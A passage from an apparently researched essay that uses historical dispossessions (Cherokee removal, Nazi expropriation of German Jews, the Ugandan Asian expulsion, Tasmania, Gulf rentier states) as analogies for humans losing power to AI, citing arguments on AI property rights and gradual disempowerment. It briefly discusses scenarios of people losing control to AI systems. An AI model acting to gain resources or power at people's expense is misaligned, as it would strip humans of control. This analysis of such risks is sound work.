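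Wiblin similarly suggested to Duvenaud that someone who cares about machines' preferences might worry less about handing them resources. Duvenaud replied that nobody has to choose yet. As long as people keep control, they can create a future full of AI systems if they decide it would be wonderful, but if they lose control, competition may produce a future that nobody would have chosen.

An English landowner in 1880 could have made an argument much like Duvenaud's, that the landed classes should keep control of Parliament and give everyone else the vote once they were sure it was a good idea. Most of the population would have been right to reject this, since the landowners had an obvious interest in never being sure. But those people already existed and could say that they wanted the vote. Duvenaud's argument is stronger than the landowner's as long as it remains unclear whether AI systems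 want anything at all.

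## The Cherokee Nation and its treaties with the United States

The Cherokee grew in numbers and prosperity for forty years, then lost land that they had held since before the United States existed and that the United States had promised by treaty to leave to them. Japan's samurai, by contrast, lost an income that their own government paid them.

### Growth under the treaties

In the eighteenth century the Cherokee lived by hunting and growing maize in and around the southern Appalachians. They signed their first treaty with the United States in 1785. The second, the Treaty of Holston of 1791, guaranteed them all the land they had not ceded and promised farm tools so that they could become "herdsmen and cultivators." Charles Royce, in *The Cherokee Nation of Indians* (1887), describes quick and steady progress from then on. Around 1820 the federal agent to the Cherokee told the War Department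 that they no longer needed its help.

Between 1809 and 1824, the number of ploughs in the Cherokee Nation rose fivefold and the number of wagons nearly sixfold, according to Daily Kos' *Indians 101* (2024). The Cherokee legislature ordered the 1824 census, and the Cherokee newspaper printed the results to show that the Cherokee were "civilized," as the online archive DPLA notes. But Wishart's *Evidence of Surplus Production in the Cherokee Nation Prior to Removal* (1995) also found that most Cherokee households grew more food than they needed.

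In the early 1820s the silversmith Sequoyah completed a system for writing Cherokee. In 1827 elected delegates adopted a constitution with a legislature, a principal chief and a supreme court. Only free men could vote, and the constitution excluded most people of African descent. Cherokee owners held 1,592 people in slavery by 1835, and the nation's growing wealth came partly from their labour.

The white population around them was growing much faster. The table combines an 1809 count from *Cherokee Indians*, a letter by the federal agent Meigs; the 1835 census that the ethnographer James Mooney reports; and United States census figures for Georgia.

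| | Around 1810 | 1830s | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cherokee in the Southeast | 12,357 (1809) | 16,542 (1835) | Up by a third |
| White residents of Georgia | About 145,000 (1810) | About 297,000 (1830) | Doubled |
| White Georgians per Cherokee | 12 | 18 | Up by half |

The Cherokee Nation was losing land while it made these gains. After a series of cessions, it had just under 7.9 million acres left in 1835, in parts of Georgia, Alabama, Tennessee and North Carolina. That was slightly more than the area of Belgium, or about 475 acres for each Cherokee.

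### How the guarantee failed

The federal government had also made a promise to Georgia. In 1802, in exchange for the state's claims to land further west, it agreed to buy out Indian claims inside Georgia as soon as it could do so peacefully and on reasonable terms. It could keep its promises to both Georgia and the Cherokee only as long as the Cherokee were willing to sell.

As the Cherokee prospered, they became less willing to leave, because a family with a house, an orchard and a share in a mill had more reason to stay than a family that lived by hunting. According to *Cherokee Removal*, the prospect that they would stay permanently hardened white settlers' resolve to expel them, particularly in Georgia, where prospectors found gold on Cherokee land in 1829. By 1830 Georgia had extended its own laws over the Cherokee within its borders, forbidden their government to meet and barred them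 from testifying against white people in court.

Andrew Jackson, who became president in 1829, made removal his first priority. The Indian Removal Act of 1830 let him offer eastern nations land west of the Mississippi in exchange for their own. It passed the Senate by 28 votes to 19 and the House by 102 to 97, so three changed votes in the House would have defeated it. The historian Jeffrey Ostler doubts that its defeat would have saved the Cherokee. He points out in Humanities' *Trails of Tears, Plural* (2024) that most opponents objected to Georgia's coercion, not to removal itself.

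The Cherokee also went to court. In 1831 the Supreme Court ruled that they were a "domestic dependent nation" and therefore could not sue Georgia before the Court. Georgia then arrested Samuel Worcester, a missionary living among the Cherokee without a state permit. Worcester was a United States citizen, so the Court could hear his case, and in *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832) it ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land. Jackson did not enforce the ruling. Georgia kept Worcester in prison until January 1833, and by then it had begun giving Cherokee land to white residents by lottery.

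In December 1835 twenty Cherokee signed the Treaty of New Echota, which exchanged all Cherokee territory in the East for $5 million and land in what is now Oklahoma. The signers believed removal was inevitable and it was better to get something for the land. Mooney notes that no officer of the Cherokee Nation took part, and that its leaders sent Congress protests with nearly 16,000 signatures, almost as many as there were Cherokee. The Senate still ratified the treaty by 31 votes to 15, though it would have fallen short of the required two-thirds majority if one supporter had voted against it.

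In the new treaty, the United States promised to protect the Cherokee in the West from intruders, much as it had in the East. The treaty also entitled them to a delegate in the House of Representatives whenever Congress made provision for one, and the Cherokee Nation was still asking for that seat in the 2020s. The new promises were no easier to enforce than the old ones. The United States had promised not to include the western land in any state without Cherokee consent, but in 1907 Congress made it part of Oklahoma.

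### Deaths and losses

Few Cherokee left voluntarily. In May 1838 the army began forcing the rest from their homes into camps, where many died of measles, dysentery and fevers before the journey west began. Most of the survivors travelled that autumn and winter. The State of Tennessee notes in its account of the route that nobody kept an accurate record of the deaths. Estimates differ widely.

| Who made the estimate | Deaths |
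|---|---|
| Royce (1887) | Perhaps 10 per cent of the nation, or about 1,700 people |
| Gregg and Wishart (2012) | Under 3,000 |
| Elizur Butler, a missionary doctor who travelled with the Cherokee | Over 4,000 |
| Ostler (2024) | About 2,000 in the camps and 2,000 to 3,000 on the journey or soon after it |

Butler's figure became the standard one, and the National Park Service's *What happened on the Trail of Tears* repeats it. He was a sympathetic witness, since Georgia had imprisoned him with Worcester. The estimates also depend on which deaths they include, because people continued to die of hunger and disease after they arrived.

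In *The price of Cherokee removal*, the economists Gregg and Wishart (2012) conclude that the largest cost to the Cherokee was the uncompensated value of their land, followed by lost farm output. The treaty price was about 63 cents an acre, plus land in the West, while the federal government charged at least $1.25 an acre for public land. As a share of one year's output, removal cost the Cherokee more than any major war has cost the American population.

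Removal also divided the survivors. In 1839 opponents of the treaty killed three of its leading signers. Royce thought removal had set the nation back at least 25 years, partly because feuds over the treaty made people's property insecure and gave them less reason to work for more. Even so, within five years the Cherokee had eleven schools and a printing press. The Cherokee Nation now has about 450,000 citizens.

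### Was removal a mistake by the stronger side?

Removal looks like a clear example of a rich but weaker group losing its property once the balance of power had shifted, but Guive Assadi argues in *The case for AI property rights* that it was a bad decision for the United States too. His essay claims that AI systems with property of their own would have reason to respect people's property, so he needs to explain cases in which a stronger group took a weaker one's land. He doesn't defend removal morally.

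In Assadi's account, President Thomas Jefferson had a better plan. If Indian nations took up modern farming, they would need much less land, and the United States could acquire the rest without harming them. The Cherokee did take up farming, and the plan was working until Jackson abandoned it because of racist ideology and because the government couldn't keep settlers off Cherokee land. Other nations then had good reason to distrust American offers, which made later wars longer and more expensive.

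In the podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Assadi suggested that nations that farmed might need only a tenth of their land. A tenth of what the Cherokee held in 1835 would have given a family of five about 240 acres, enough for a large farm. The United States could have had the other nine-tenths without a march that killed thousands.

Jefferson's own letters make him a less reliable contrast with Jackson. In *President Thomas Jefferson to William Henry Harrison*, a private letter of 1803, he hoped that Indians would become farmers and sell their spare forests. But he also wanted influential Indians to run up debts at government trading posts so that they would give up land to clear the debts. He expected the nations eventually to become American citizens or move across the Mississippi. He wrote that "we have only to shut our hand to crush them," and proposed to seize all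 the land of any nation that resisted by force.

That same year he told his secretary of war to press the Cherokee and other nations for land immediately, because the arrival of the French in New Orleans would make those nations less willing to sell. The letter, *Thomas Jefferson to Henry Dearborn*, shows how much the price depended on relative power, since the land was the same whether or not the French were nearby. Assadi concedes much of this, telling Filan that Jefferson had in mind a "semi-coerced sale" and that the plan was economically rational but not necessarily just.

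Jackson claimed to be following the same policy. He called the Removal Act the "happy consummation" of nearly thirty years of effort, though he had an obvious motive for saying so. Ostler agrees that removal had broad support and was not the idea of one bad president. In the 1830s and 1840s the United States moved about 88,000 people west, including Potawatomis, Shawnees and other northern nations who had neither gold nor a dispute with Georgia.

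Weak policing explains even less. In 1838 the government sent about 7,000 soldiers and militiamen to remove the Cherokee, and it could have sent some of them to remove settlers years earlier. Late in 1832, a few months after ignoring the Worcester ruling, Jackson threatened to use force against South Carolina for refusing to collect federal tariffs. He may have avoided confronting Georgia partly to keep it from joining South Carolina. If so, he lacked a political reason to help the Cherokee, who had no votes to offer him.

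It is hard to test the claim that other nations later fought the United States because of what had happened to the Cherokee. The Seminoles of Florida fought removal from 1835 to 1842, in a war that killed about 1,500 American soldiers and cost the government perhaps $30 million, six times what it had agreed to pay the Cherokee. But the Seminoles were resisting their own removal, so their war isn't evidence for the claim. Many nations kept signing treaties with the United States until Congress ended the practice in 1871. They probably didn't trust American promises much, but as settlers surrounded them they had little choice but to negotiate.

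### Who gained from the land

Removal may have been a very good bargain for the people who got the land, even if Assadi is right that it was a bad one for the United States. Gregg and Wishart, quoted in the blog post *March of Tears* (2018), put the total social cost at $9.24 million in 1838 dollars. They estimate that American taxpayers bore roughly 44 per cent of it, or about $4 million. That was about 25 cents per person in a population of some 16 million.

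Georgia's lottery gave out 160-acre farm lots for a small fee. At the federal minimum price, each would have cost $200, so a winner could gain hundreds of times what removal cost him as a taxpayer. Some lots were steep or barren, and *Coveted Lands* (Rozema 2012) finds that cotton was not a major crop on former Cherokee land in the decade after removal. But even poor land was worth the small fee, and Georgia's politicians could take credit for giving it out.

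Georgians got most of the benefit from the Cherokee land in their state, while people elsewhere paid much of the cost, so the cost did little to restrain Georgia. Filan similarly told Assadi that it would have been hard for the United States to police its own president. Assadi replied that this reflected a bad political system or voters with bad preferences. That may be true, but a group in the Cherokee's position still has to live with whatever political system the stronger side has.

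Other property owners had little reason to fear that they would be next. White Americans' land titles remained among the most secure in the world after 1838, and many were to land that had recently belonged to Indian nations. A government can apparently break its promises to one group and keep them to another, provided everyone can tell which group they belong to. Filan suggested that a first seizure might still make further seizures more likely, and Assadi agreed that this was somewhat concerning.

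### Tasmania

Assadi accepts that total expropriation probably did serve the British when they colonised Tasmania, an island south of mainland Australia. He considers it the most plausible case in which such a seizure was clearly rational for the stronger side. Rising seas had cut the Tasmanians off about 12,000 years ago, and he believes their small population gradually lost much of its technology, though he acknowledges the evidence is disputed. He argues that the British took everything because the technological gap was enormous, the two peoples had never shared a system of property, and the Tasmanians had no authorities the British could negotiate with.

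The gap in power was large. Britain founded its first settlement in Tasmania in 1803, and sheep farmers soon wanted the grasslands where Tasmanians hunted. Tasmanian bands killed about 200 colonists in the fighting of the 1820s and early 1830s, but the colonists killed far more Tasmanians, and disease probably killed many others. By the mid-1830s the colonial government had sent nearly all the survivors, roughly 200 people, to Flinders Island. Only 47 were still living there when the government closed the settlement in 1847.

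Historians have challenged the claim that negotiation was impossible. From 1830 George Augustus Robinson, an agent of the colonial government, travelled across the island with Tasmanian guides and persuaded band after band to stop fighting. The Australian historian Henry Reynolds argues that these talks amounted to a treaty, under which the Tasmanians expected to return to their own country. In 1846 some of the people on Flinders Island petitioned Queen Victoria, saying they had given up their land by agreement and kept their side of it. Other historians doubt that Robinson had the authority to promise so much, or that he meant to keep his word. On either view, the Tasmanians had leaders who could talk with the British and end the fighting.

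As Assadi notes, the Tasmanians didn't die out completely, because some women had children with seal hunters on nearby islands. Their descendants are part of Tasmania's Aboriginal community today.

If Reynolds is right, the Tasmanians and the Cherokee had more in common than Assadi allows. The Cherokee had most of what Assadi thinks the Tasmanians lacked, including a written constitution, recognised leaders and decades of trade with their neighbours, and they still lost their homeland. These advantages may have affected how much they got for it. The United States felt obliged to obtain a treaty, even a fraudulent one, and that treaty gave the Cherokee money, new land and a legal claim that their descendants still use. The Tasmanians had only a spoken agreement, which the British could more easily deny.

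## Wealthy minorities that lost political protection: German Jews and Ugandan Asians

The United States took Cherokee land from people it regarded as a separate nation, whereas German Jews and Ugandan Asians lost their property to the government of the country they lived in. The courts there had previously protected their property much like anyone else's. The dispossession took eight years in Germany and about three months in Uganda, although Ugandan governments had been restricting Asians' rights for several years beforehand.

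### Germany from 1933 to 1941

About 500,000 Jews lived in Germany in 1933, less than 1 per cent of the population. They had had full legal equality since 1871, and some had become judges, professors and government ministers. They lost this influence soon after Adolf Hitler became chancellor in January 1933. In April the government dismissed most Jewish civil servants, at first sparing those who had fought in the First World War. In 1935 it took away Jews' citizenship and their right to vote, though by then no German could vote for any party except the Nazis.

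Jews' legal hold on their property lasted longer. Ritschl (2019) finds in *Financial Destruction* that before 1938 the government had no special tax on Jews who stayed in Germany. Tax offices concentrated on those who left. Many Jews still lost businesses through boycotts, threats and sales under pressure.

Officials used rules that an earlier government had introduced in 1931 to stop rich people moving money abroad during a financial crisis. Emigrants whose wealth exceeded a threshold had to pay a quarter of it in tax, and the Nazi government lowered the threshold so that middle-class families had to pay too. Emigrants then had to exchange their remaining marks through the central bank, which converted only part of the money into foreign currency and kept the rest in blocked accounts. The table uses Ritschl's estimates to show what a family with 100,000 marks could take abroad.

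| Year of leaving | Share of remaining money converted | Amount the family could take abroad |
|---|---|---|
| 1933 | 50% | 37,500 marks |
| 1934 | 80% | 60,000 marks |
| 1935 | 35% | 26,250 marks |
| 1936 | 19% | 14,250 marks |
| 1937 | 10% | 7,500 marks |

These amounts are probably too high because they are based on the assumption that officials treated Jews like other emigrants. Hamburg's currency office treated departing Jews as suspected smugglers, which gave it an excuse to confiscate more. The Economics Ministry adopted this system nationwide in 1936.

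A family with no savings lost little by leaving, if it could find a country that would admit it, but a family with a shop or factory had to give it up, and the price of leaving rose almost every year. Ritschl suspects that richer Jews stayed longer for this reason, which would mean that their wealth put them in greater danger, though historians know little about who left when.

In April 1938 the government ordered the remaining Jews with more than 5,000 marks to report all their property at home and abroad, and extended the order to their non-Jewish spouses. On the night of 9 November Nazi gangs burned synagogues and wrecked Jewish shops across the country. Three days later Hermann Göring, who ran the economic plan for rearmament, fined Germany's Jews one billion marks for their supposed hostility to the German people. According to the Jewish Museum Berlin, the tax offices could send out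 bills by early December because they already had the April register. Officials circulated the Reich Economy Ministry's *Registration of Jewish Assets* (1938), a confidential summary with a note on how much of the property the government could seize immediately.

The levy took 20 per cent of registered wealth in four instalments. When this looked likely to fall short of a billion marks, the government added a fifth. Meanwhile new decrees forced Jews to sell businesses, land and valuables, often far below their value.

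Finally, in November 1941, the government confiscated the property of all Jews who had left Germany and of any who left later. Deportation counted as leaving, so the state took the property of people it was sending to their deaths. Officials also made deportees hand over a quarter of their remaining cash, supposedly to pay for food on the journey. Some elderly people signed contracts to buy a place in what they thought was an old people's home at Theresienstadt, which was a ghetto and transit camp. The Nazis and their collaborators murdered at least 160,000 German Jews.

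| Measure | Period | Million marks |
|---|---|---|
| Emigration tax | 1933–45 | 941 |
| Emigrants' money left in blocked accounts | 1933–37 | 527 |
| Levy after the November pogrom | 1938–40 | 1,127 |
| Confiscations under the 1938 decrees | 1938–44 | 54 |
| Confiscations from emigrants and deportees | 1942–44 | 778 |

Some of the blocked money may be counted twice, since the state later confiscated what remained in the accounts. The table also leaves out private buyers' gains from forced sales. Ritschl estimates that the state took between just over half and 70 per cent of the wealth registered in 1938, and he is undecided about how much of the rest went to private buyers and how much the owners spent to stay alive.

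### How rich German Jews were

German newspapers in the 1930s put Jewish wealth at 10 to 20 billion marks. Ritschl estimates 5.5 to 6.5 billion, and the lower figure was about 7 per cent of one year's German output. He calculates that Jews made up 0.77 per cent of the population and owned about 0.75 per cent of the country's buildings, land and equipment. Their share rises to between 1 and 1.6 per cent if public property is left out. Jews were better educated than other Germans on average but not much richer.

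Ritschl rejects the theory that the Nazis murdered Jews for their money, because Jews had too little of it. But many Germans believed that Jews were rich, and this belief helped to make Jews a target. Apparently a group can be harmed because others think it is wealthy, even if it doesn't have much wealth.

In 1936 the Nazi government considered a special levy on Jews but shelved it, possibly because it feared economic retaliation from abroad. It imposed the levy two years later. The government also accepted economic damage at home. Ritschl cites a study which found that shares in companies with Jewish managers did about 10 per cent worse than the rest of the German market throughout the 1930s, whether or not the owners were Jewish. Shareholders bore that loss, and by then they had little power to object.

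German Jews lost most of their influence within three years of 1933, but those who stayed could in principle keep their property for five. Like a British duke in 1914, a Jewish businessman who still had his firm in 1936 had some evidence that he could live without political rights, but he had far less time to change his mind.

### Uganda before the expulsion

South Asians settled in Uganda under British rule, many of them as traders, and never had much political power. *Reconstructing Income Inequality in a Colonial Cash Crop Economy* describes a colony in which South Asians controlled the trade and processing of crops, Europeans held the senior government posts, and African farmers grew the cotton and coffee. When Uganda became independent in 1962, the South Asians lost the government that had protected them.

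According to the online encyclopedia article *Expulsion of Asians from Uganda*, Asians made up 1 per cent of Uganda's population and earned a fifth of national income. Nation's *Years after exile, Ugandan Indians regain status of economic pillars* adds that they ran 90 per cent of businesses and accounted for 90 per cent of tax revenue. The tax figure is hard to reconcile with the income figure, because together they imply that Asians paid tax at 36 times everyone else's rate. The tax figure may include taxes that Asian firms collected from their customers, or it may be wrong. Either way, nobody doubts that Asians dominated trade.

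Ugandan Asians lost legal protection in stages, in Britain as well as in Uganda. Awaaz Magazine's *What Have We Learnt Over A Half Century?* reports that Uganda's rules denied citizenship by birth to at least 90 per cent of its Asians. In 1968 Britain restricted the entry of non-white people who held British passports but had no family ties to Britain, so many Ugandan Asians had no secure right to live in either country. President Milton Obote then introduced the 1969 Trade Licensing Act. Taylor's *Claiming Kabale* describes how local officials used it against Asian traders in small towns. In 1970 Obote's government nationalised foreign businesses and offered, according to *We will pay compensation from future profits*, to pay the owners out of the businesses' future profits.

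Idi Amin, the army commander, overthrew Obote in January 1971. His government cancelled some 12,000 Asians' applications for citizenship in April 1972, according to the Daily Monitor's *Inside final days of Idi Amin’s chaotic expulsion of Asians* (2021). On 4 August he ordered Asians to leave within 90 days and accused them of sabotaging the economy.

### Who left and who took over

Estimates of the number expelled range from about 50,000 to 76,000, the figure in The Economist's *From Kampala to the Cabinet Room*. Van Hear (2012), in *Four decades after the expulsion of Ugandan Asians*, puts the Asian population at around 60,000, about half of them with British passports. Most of those expelled could take only a small amount of cash. In 1973 the government issued a decree, now the *Assets of Departed Asians Act*, requiring departing Asians to declare what they owned. German officials had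 used their register of Jewish property to gain control of what Jews still held, but Amin's government already had the Asians' buildings and stock when it issued this decree.

The government reallocated 5,655 firms, farms, ranches and estates. Daily Monitor's *Asian expulsion plunges economy into a tailspin* reports that it made army officers general managers of the beer and soft-drink companies. The government also gave many shops to people who didn't know how to run or restock them. For some months Amin toured shops in the capital, Kampala, two or three times a week, telling new owners to rearrange their stock or keep better accounts. The Independent found that the prices of imported and manufactured goods still rose steeply in late 1973.

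Uganda's economy grew fast in the 1960s, but by the mid-1970s it suffered from inflation, shortages and falling production. The encyclopedia article says that real wages fell by 90 per cent in less than a decade. The Economist calls the expulsion decree "an act of economic suicide." It is uncertain how much of the collapse the expulsion caused, because Amin's government was violent and incompetent in many other ways, hundreds of British and American teachers and officials left, foreign countries boycotted Uganda, and the world economy was in trouble. It seems fairly clear that the loss of urban taxpayers shifted the burden to farmers, who responded by growing fewer export crops, as Daily Monitor's *Aftermath of the Asian expulsion on Uganda’s economy* describes.

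Ugandan Asians were therefore about as useful to their country as a minority can be, but Amin expelled them anyway. He may not have foreseen the damage or may not have cared. The expulsion hurt farmers and wage-earners, but it gave Amin thousands of businesses to hand out to soldiers and supporters. A ruling faction can similarly gain from a war its country would be better off avoiding. Amin held power for more than six years after the order, until Tanzanian troops and Ugandan exiles drove him out in 1979.

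Under a later government, Uganda's *Expropriated Properties Act* (1982) allowed former owners to reclaim their property. By May 1984 Uganda had received 1,696 applications worldwide, according to a British parliamentary answer (Hansard, 1984). That is less than a third of the number of businesses and farms Uganda had given away, though one application could cover several properties. Yoweri Museveni, president since 1986, encouraged Asians to return in the 1990s, later explaining that "it is the ownership that matters," whatever a person's citizenship. The process was slow and often corrupt, and a parliamentary committee was still reporting fraud in 2020, according to Real Muloodi, a Ugandan property site. Still, by Nation's estimate, Asians are now less than 1 per cent of the population and pay up to 65 per cent of taxes.

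German Jews and their heirs could also reclaim some property, but only after other countries defeated Germany in war. In both countries, restitution came only after the government that took the property fell, and a person of fifty might not live that long.

### The problem of choosing disasters

The cases of German Jews and Ugandan Asians are famous because they ended so badly. To estimate how often rich minorities with little power lose their property, a historian would also have to count the groups that nobody writes about. Nobody seems to have done this, and it would be hard to decide which groups to include.

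Asian minorities also dominated trade in Kenya and Tanzania, which became independent at about the same time as Uganda. Asians came under pressure in all three countries but lost everything only in Uganda. Tanzania nationalised rented buildings in 1971, most of them Asian-owned. Kenya restricted non-citizens' trade in the late 1960s, and many Asians left, but the government never expelled the rest, and their descendants remain prominent in Kenyan business.

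Rare disasters can matter a great deal to people who live with the risk for a long time. A group with a 0.5 per cent chance of losing everything in any given year has about a 78 per cent chance of getting through fifty years unharmed and a 61 per cent chance of getting through a century. Most members would live comfortably all their lives, and most observers would call the group safe.

### Why some trading minorities were left in peace

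Jha (2013), in *Trade, Institutions, and Ethnic Tolerance*, compared towns across South Asia to find out where Hindus and Muslims lived together peacefully. Pilgrimage to Mecca gave Muslims access to a huge textile market there, which let them dominate trade across the Indian Ocean from about the eighth century until Europeans ended their advantage in the seventeenth. Jha found that towns that had been ports in that period had about a fifth as many Hindu-Muslim riots as similar towns between 1850 and 1950, and still had about half as many between 1950 and 1995.

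The old ports were poorer and more mixed than other towns, which people usually expect to cause more violence. To check whether Muslim traders had simply chosen tolerant places to settle, Jha looked at towns that became ports because the medieval coastline gave them a natural harbour, which traders needed for shelter from storms. He found the same pattern. Ports that silted up and lost their trade stayed peaceful, while modern ports with no medieval trade were no calmer than other towns.

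Jha explains the difference with a model in which people can trade with their neighbours, attack them or leave. Someone who competes with a minority can take its property and get rid of a rival by attacking it, while someone who depends on its services loses them if it leaves. This dependence protects the minority only if others can't seize or copy what it offers. They can't easily do that with a trading network that links a town to Mecca, but they can with land, machines and money. The gains also have to reach the majority. In the Indian ports, any Muslim could join the trade, and competition among Muslims kept prices down for Hindus.

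The Bohras, a Muslim community descended partly from Hindu converts, were one of the minorities that prospered under these conditions. Their leaders left Ahmadabad around 1657 to escape religious persecution and later made the port of Surat their headquarters. One seventeenth-century Bohra merchant there was among the richest in the world, and an official British survey of 1899 described Surat's Bohras as mostly well-to-do. They were a small group without a state of their own, but they kept their wealth and their neighbours' goodwill.

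Bohras concentrated on trades that many Hindus avoided, such as hardware, glassware and leather. Their religious leader could enforce this, and he once refused a shopkeeper in Mombasa permission to switch from hardware to food. Bohras also paid for clinics that treated non-Bohras, and they sent help after floods and riots.

Jha thinks that Asians in East Africa lacked this kind of sharing. Their trading networks depended on family ties, so outsiders couldn't join and a small group kept most of the profits. Some bought protection from politicians, who then had a reason to allow occasional attacks to show that the protection was worth buying. Jha names one exception, the Ismailis, a Muslim community related to the Bohras, who refused to pay bribes and funded public services instead. But Amin expelled Uganda's Ismailis along with the other Asians, so local goodwill may prevent a riot but not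 an expulsion ordered by a head of state.

The Jews of Salonica, a port in the Ottoman Empire, show this limit even more clearly. Refugees from Spain settled there after 1492 with trading links that their neighbours lacked, and their community lived in relative peace for four centuries. The German army occupied the city in 1941. It had no ties to the city's merchants and did not depend on them, and in 1943 it deported nearly all of Salonica's Jews to Auschwitz.

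Jha measured riots, which are mostly carried out by crowds. His results support the idea that people are less violent toward a minority that is useful to them, but are weaker evidence about governments that confiscate property by law.

### When rulers turn on the rich

Albertus (2015), in *A Theory of Land Reform*, argues that large-scale land seizures happen only when a ruler has broken with the landowners and courts, legislatures and officials are too weak to stop him. Dictatorships therefore redistribute more land than democracies do.

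Peru is the main example in *Explaining Patterns of Redistribution under Autocracy* (Albertus, 2022). After a coup in 1968, a military government carried out about 15,000 expropriations over twelve years, mostly from families who had dominated the country for generations. Albertus argues that this helped the officers destroy rivals who might have overthrown them, prove their loyalty to the army and gain land to give away. Most of the land went to better-off rural workers, who were best able to organise resistance if they got nothing, while the poorest largely missed out.

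The landowners' politics mattered more than their ancestry, so expropriation can happen without ethnic hatred. The theory also fits parts of the German and Ugandan cases. Hitler and Amin both ruled by decree, no parliament or court could overrule them, and Amin rewarded his army with the property he seized. The theory explains less about Germany, where Jews held too little land or power to threaten the government.

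### Owning property without being needed

People who live comfortably on land, shares or savings but whose work nobody needs would hold wealth that Jha's model treats as easy to seize, and their neighbours would lose little if they left. Skills can stop protecting people once others acquire them. Jha suggests that Spain could more easily expel its Jews in 1492 because Jewish converts to Christianity could by then do the administrative work that the Crown had relied on Jews to do. Albertus found that rulers in Peru rewarded whoever could cause them most trouble. If other rulers do the same, people who can't strike, fight or withhold anything are less likely to share in what a government redistributes.

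These cases don't show that people who lose relative influence while growing richer and safer are likely to meet the fate of German Jews. Ugandan Asians did work that the country badly needed, and the government expelled them anyway, so being needed isn't enough to keep people safe. Their expulsion also can't show that they would have been safer if they had been needed more. Hatred also determined whom governments attacked. A retired doctor in Berlin in 1938 might have lived on shares and a pension, no longer doing any work the government could use. If he was Jewish, the state took his savings and later killed him, but if he wasn't, it kept paying his pension.

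## Rich citizens with little political say in the Gulf monarchies

The citizens of Qatar, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Kuwait and Saudi Arabia are probably the closest current example of people who are comfortable without much influence. Their governments sell oil and gas, share part of the proceeds with them and seldom have to consult them. The table gives rough World Bank figures for output in 2023 and political-rights scores for the same year from Freedom House, an American research organisation. It includes Norway, another large oil producer, for comparison.

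| | Output per resident | Citizens' share of residents | Political rights (out of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qatar | $70,000–80,000 | About 12% | 7 |
| UAE | About $50,000 | About 12% | 5 |
| Kuwait | About $33,000 | About 30% | 14 |
| Saudi Arabia | About $35,000 | About 58% | 1 |
| Norway | About $88,000 | About 89% | 40 |

Output per resident understates what Gulf citizens earn, because low-paid foreign workers pull the average down. In Kuwait's official labour statistics, citizens earn around 1,500 dinars a month (about $4,900), roughly five times what foreigners earn. About four in five employed Kuwaitis work for the state, as do most employed Qataris and Emiratis. Among employed Saudis, the share is closer to half. Kuwaitis pay no income tax, use public schools and hospitals for free, receive an allowance for each child and can borrow 70,000 dinars interest-free from the state to build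 a house.

Citizens of the Gulf monarchies have little formal influence. Qataris elected 30 of the 45 members of an advisory council in 2021, but the country abolished those elections after a referendum in 2024. In the UAE, the rulers choose who may vote for half the seats on a similar council. Saudi Arabia has no elected national body. Kuwait was the exception, with an assembly that could block laws and force ministers out. Its score of 14 dates from the last full year before the emir closed the assembly. Citizens throughout the Gulf can also press their case informally, through tribal leaders, merchant families and rulers' open audiences.

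The migrant majority has neither the citizens' wealth nor their limited political say. In June 2026, 3.74 million of Kuwait's 5.31 million residents were foreigners, according to the business site People Matters. Foreigners held 78 per cent of jobs there in 2024, according to *Visit to Kuwait* (2026) by Reem Alsalem, a United Nations investigator. They need an employer's permission to leave the country and, in most cases, to change jobs. A member of a UN committee cited reports that Kuwait forcibly deported about 40,000 migrants in 2025, and Kuwait's delegation replied that the country deported people only in grave cases, according to UN Geneva's *Experts of the Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination Note Kuwait’s* (2026).

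Kuwait's economy would stop without its migrant workers, but each one is easy to replace, so they have little bargaining power. Citizens' comfort depends partly on this arrangement. The Gulf therefore shows that a privileged minority can live well without much influence, but not that a whole population can.

### Living on oil instead of taxes

The Iranian economist Hossein Mahdavy used the term "rentier state" in 1970 for a country whose government receives large, regular payments from abroad, such as oil revenue. Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani developed the idea in *The Rentier State* (1987). A government that relies on taxes needs people to work, report their earnings and hand over a share, so they can ask for something in return, as English parliaments did when kings needed money for wars. A government with oil can hire most of the engineers it needs from abroad and do without its citizens'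 money, so it has no need to bargain with them. It can also afford both generous benefits and a large police force.

Events in 2011 fit the theory quite well. As protests spread across the Arab world, the Saudi king announced about $130 billion of spending on housing, jobs and wages. Qatar raised the pay of civilian state employees by 60 per cent. Kuwait gave every citizen 1,000 dinars and more than a year of free staple foods, officially to mark national anniversaries. None of the three governments gave up any power. A ruler can later stop such spending, whereas giving citizens a vote would change who makes the decisions.

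Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine apply the same reasoning to AI in *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays published in 2025. They argue that governments and companies invest in people's education, health and freedom largely because skilled people make them richer and stronger. Like Kulveit and colleagues, they expect this incentive to weaken once AI can do nearly all the work. A government funded by taxes on the owners of AI systems might still pay everyone an income, but only out of goodwill.

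Gulf governments have been generous to people whose taxes they don't need, but they still need citizens in other ways, so this generosity may not count against Drago and Laine. Saudi Arabia relies on Saudis to staff its army, police and ministries, and any of these could turn against the royal family. A government with automated police would have less to fear. But an economy run by AI might be so productive that keeping everyone comfortable would take only a tiny share of its output, and a ruler might do it to avoid trouble.

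### Whether oil holds back democracy

The political scientist Michael Ross tested the theory in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), using data on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He found that countries that exported more oil relative to the size of their economies had less democratic governments five years later, allowing for income, religion and earlier levels of democracy. The pattern held outside the Middle East. Ross found some support for three explanations: oil-rich governments taxed less and spent more on patronage, they spent more on security forces, and their people were less likely to move into the industrial and service jobs that often go with demands for democracy.

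Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that countries with and without oil differ in many ways that such comparisons can't capture. Saudi Arabia might have been an absolute monarchy even without oil. Using data going back as far as 1800, they tested whether each country became less democratic as its own oil income grew. On the whole, countries did not, and in some of the tests higher oil income went with more democracy.

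Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the long period Haber and Menaldo studied hides a change. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in developing countries, so governments had far less of it to spend. When Andersen and Ross allowed oil's effect on democracy to differ after governments took over the industry, they found in Haber and Menaldo's own data that oil hindered democracy in the later period. Most of the evidence since then concerns dictatorships that survived when others fell, and there are few examples of oil destroying an established democracy.

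Michael Herb argues that oil makes countries richer, and richer countries tend to be more democratic. The fair comparison for Kuwait is therefore the much poorer country it would have been without oil. When he estimated countries' incomes without oil, oil's overall effect on democracy looked small. The theory also doesn't easily explain why Kuwait had the Gulf's strongest parliament despite receiving as much oil money per citizen as almost any country.

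The dispute is over whether oil keeps people from gaining influence. Whether people without influence stay poor is a separate question, and the answer varies enormously among oil states.

### The claim that most citizens are poor

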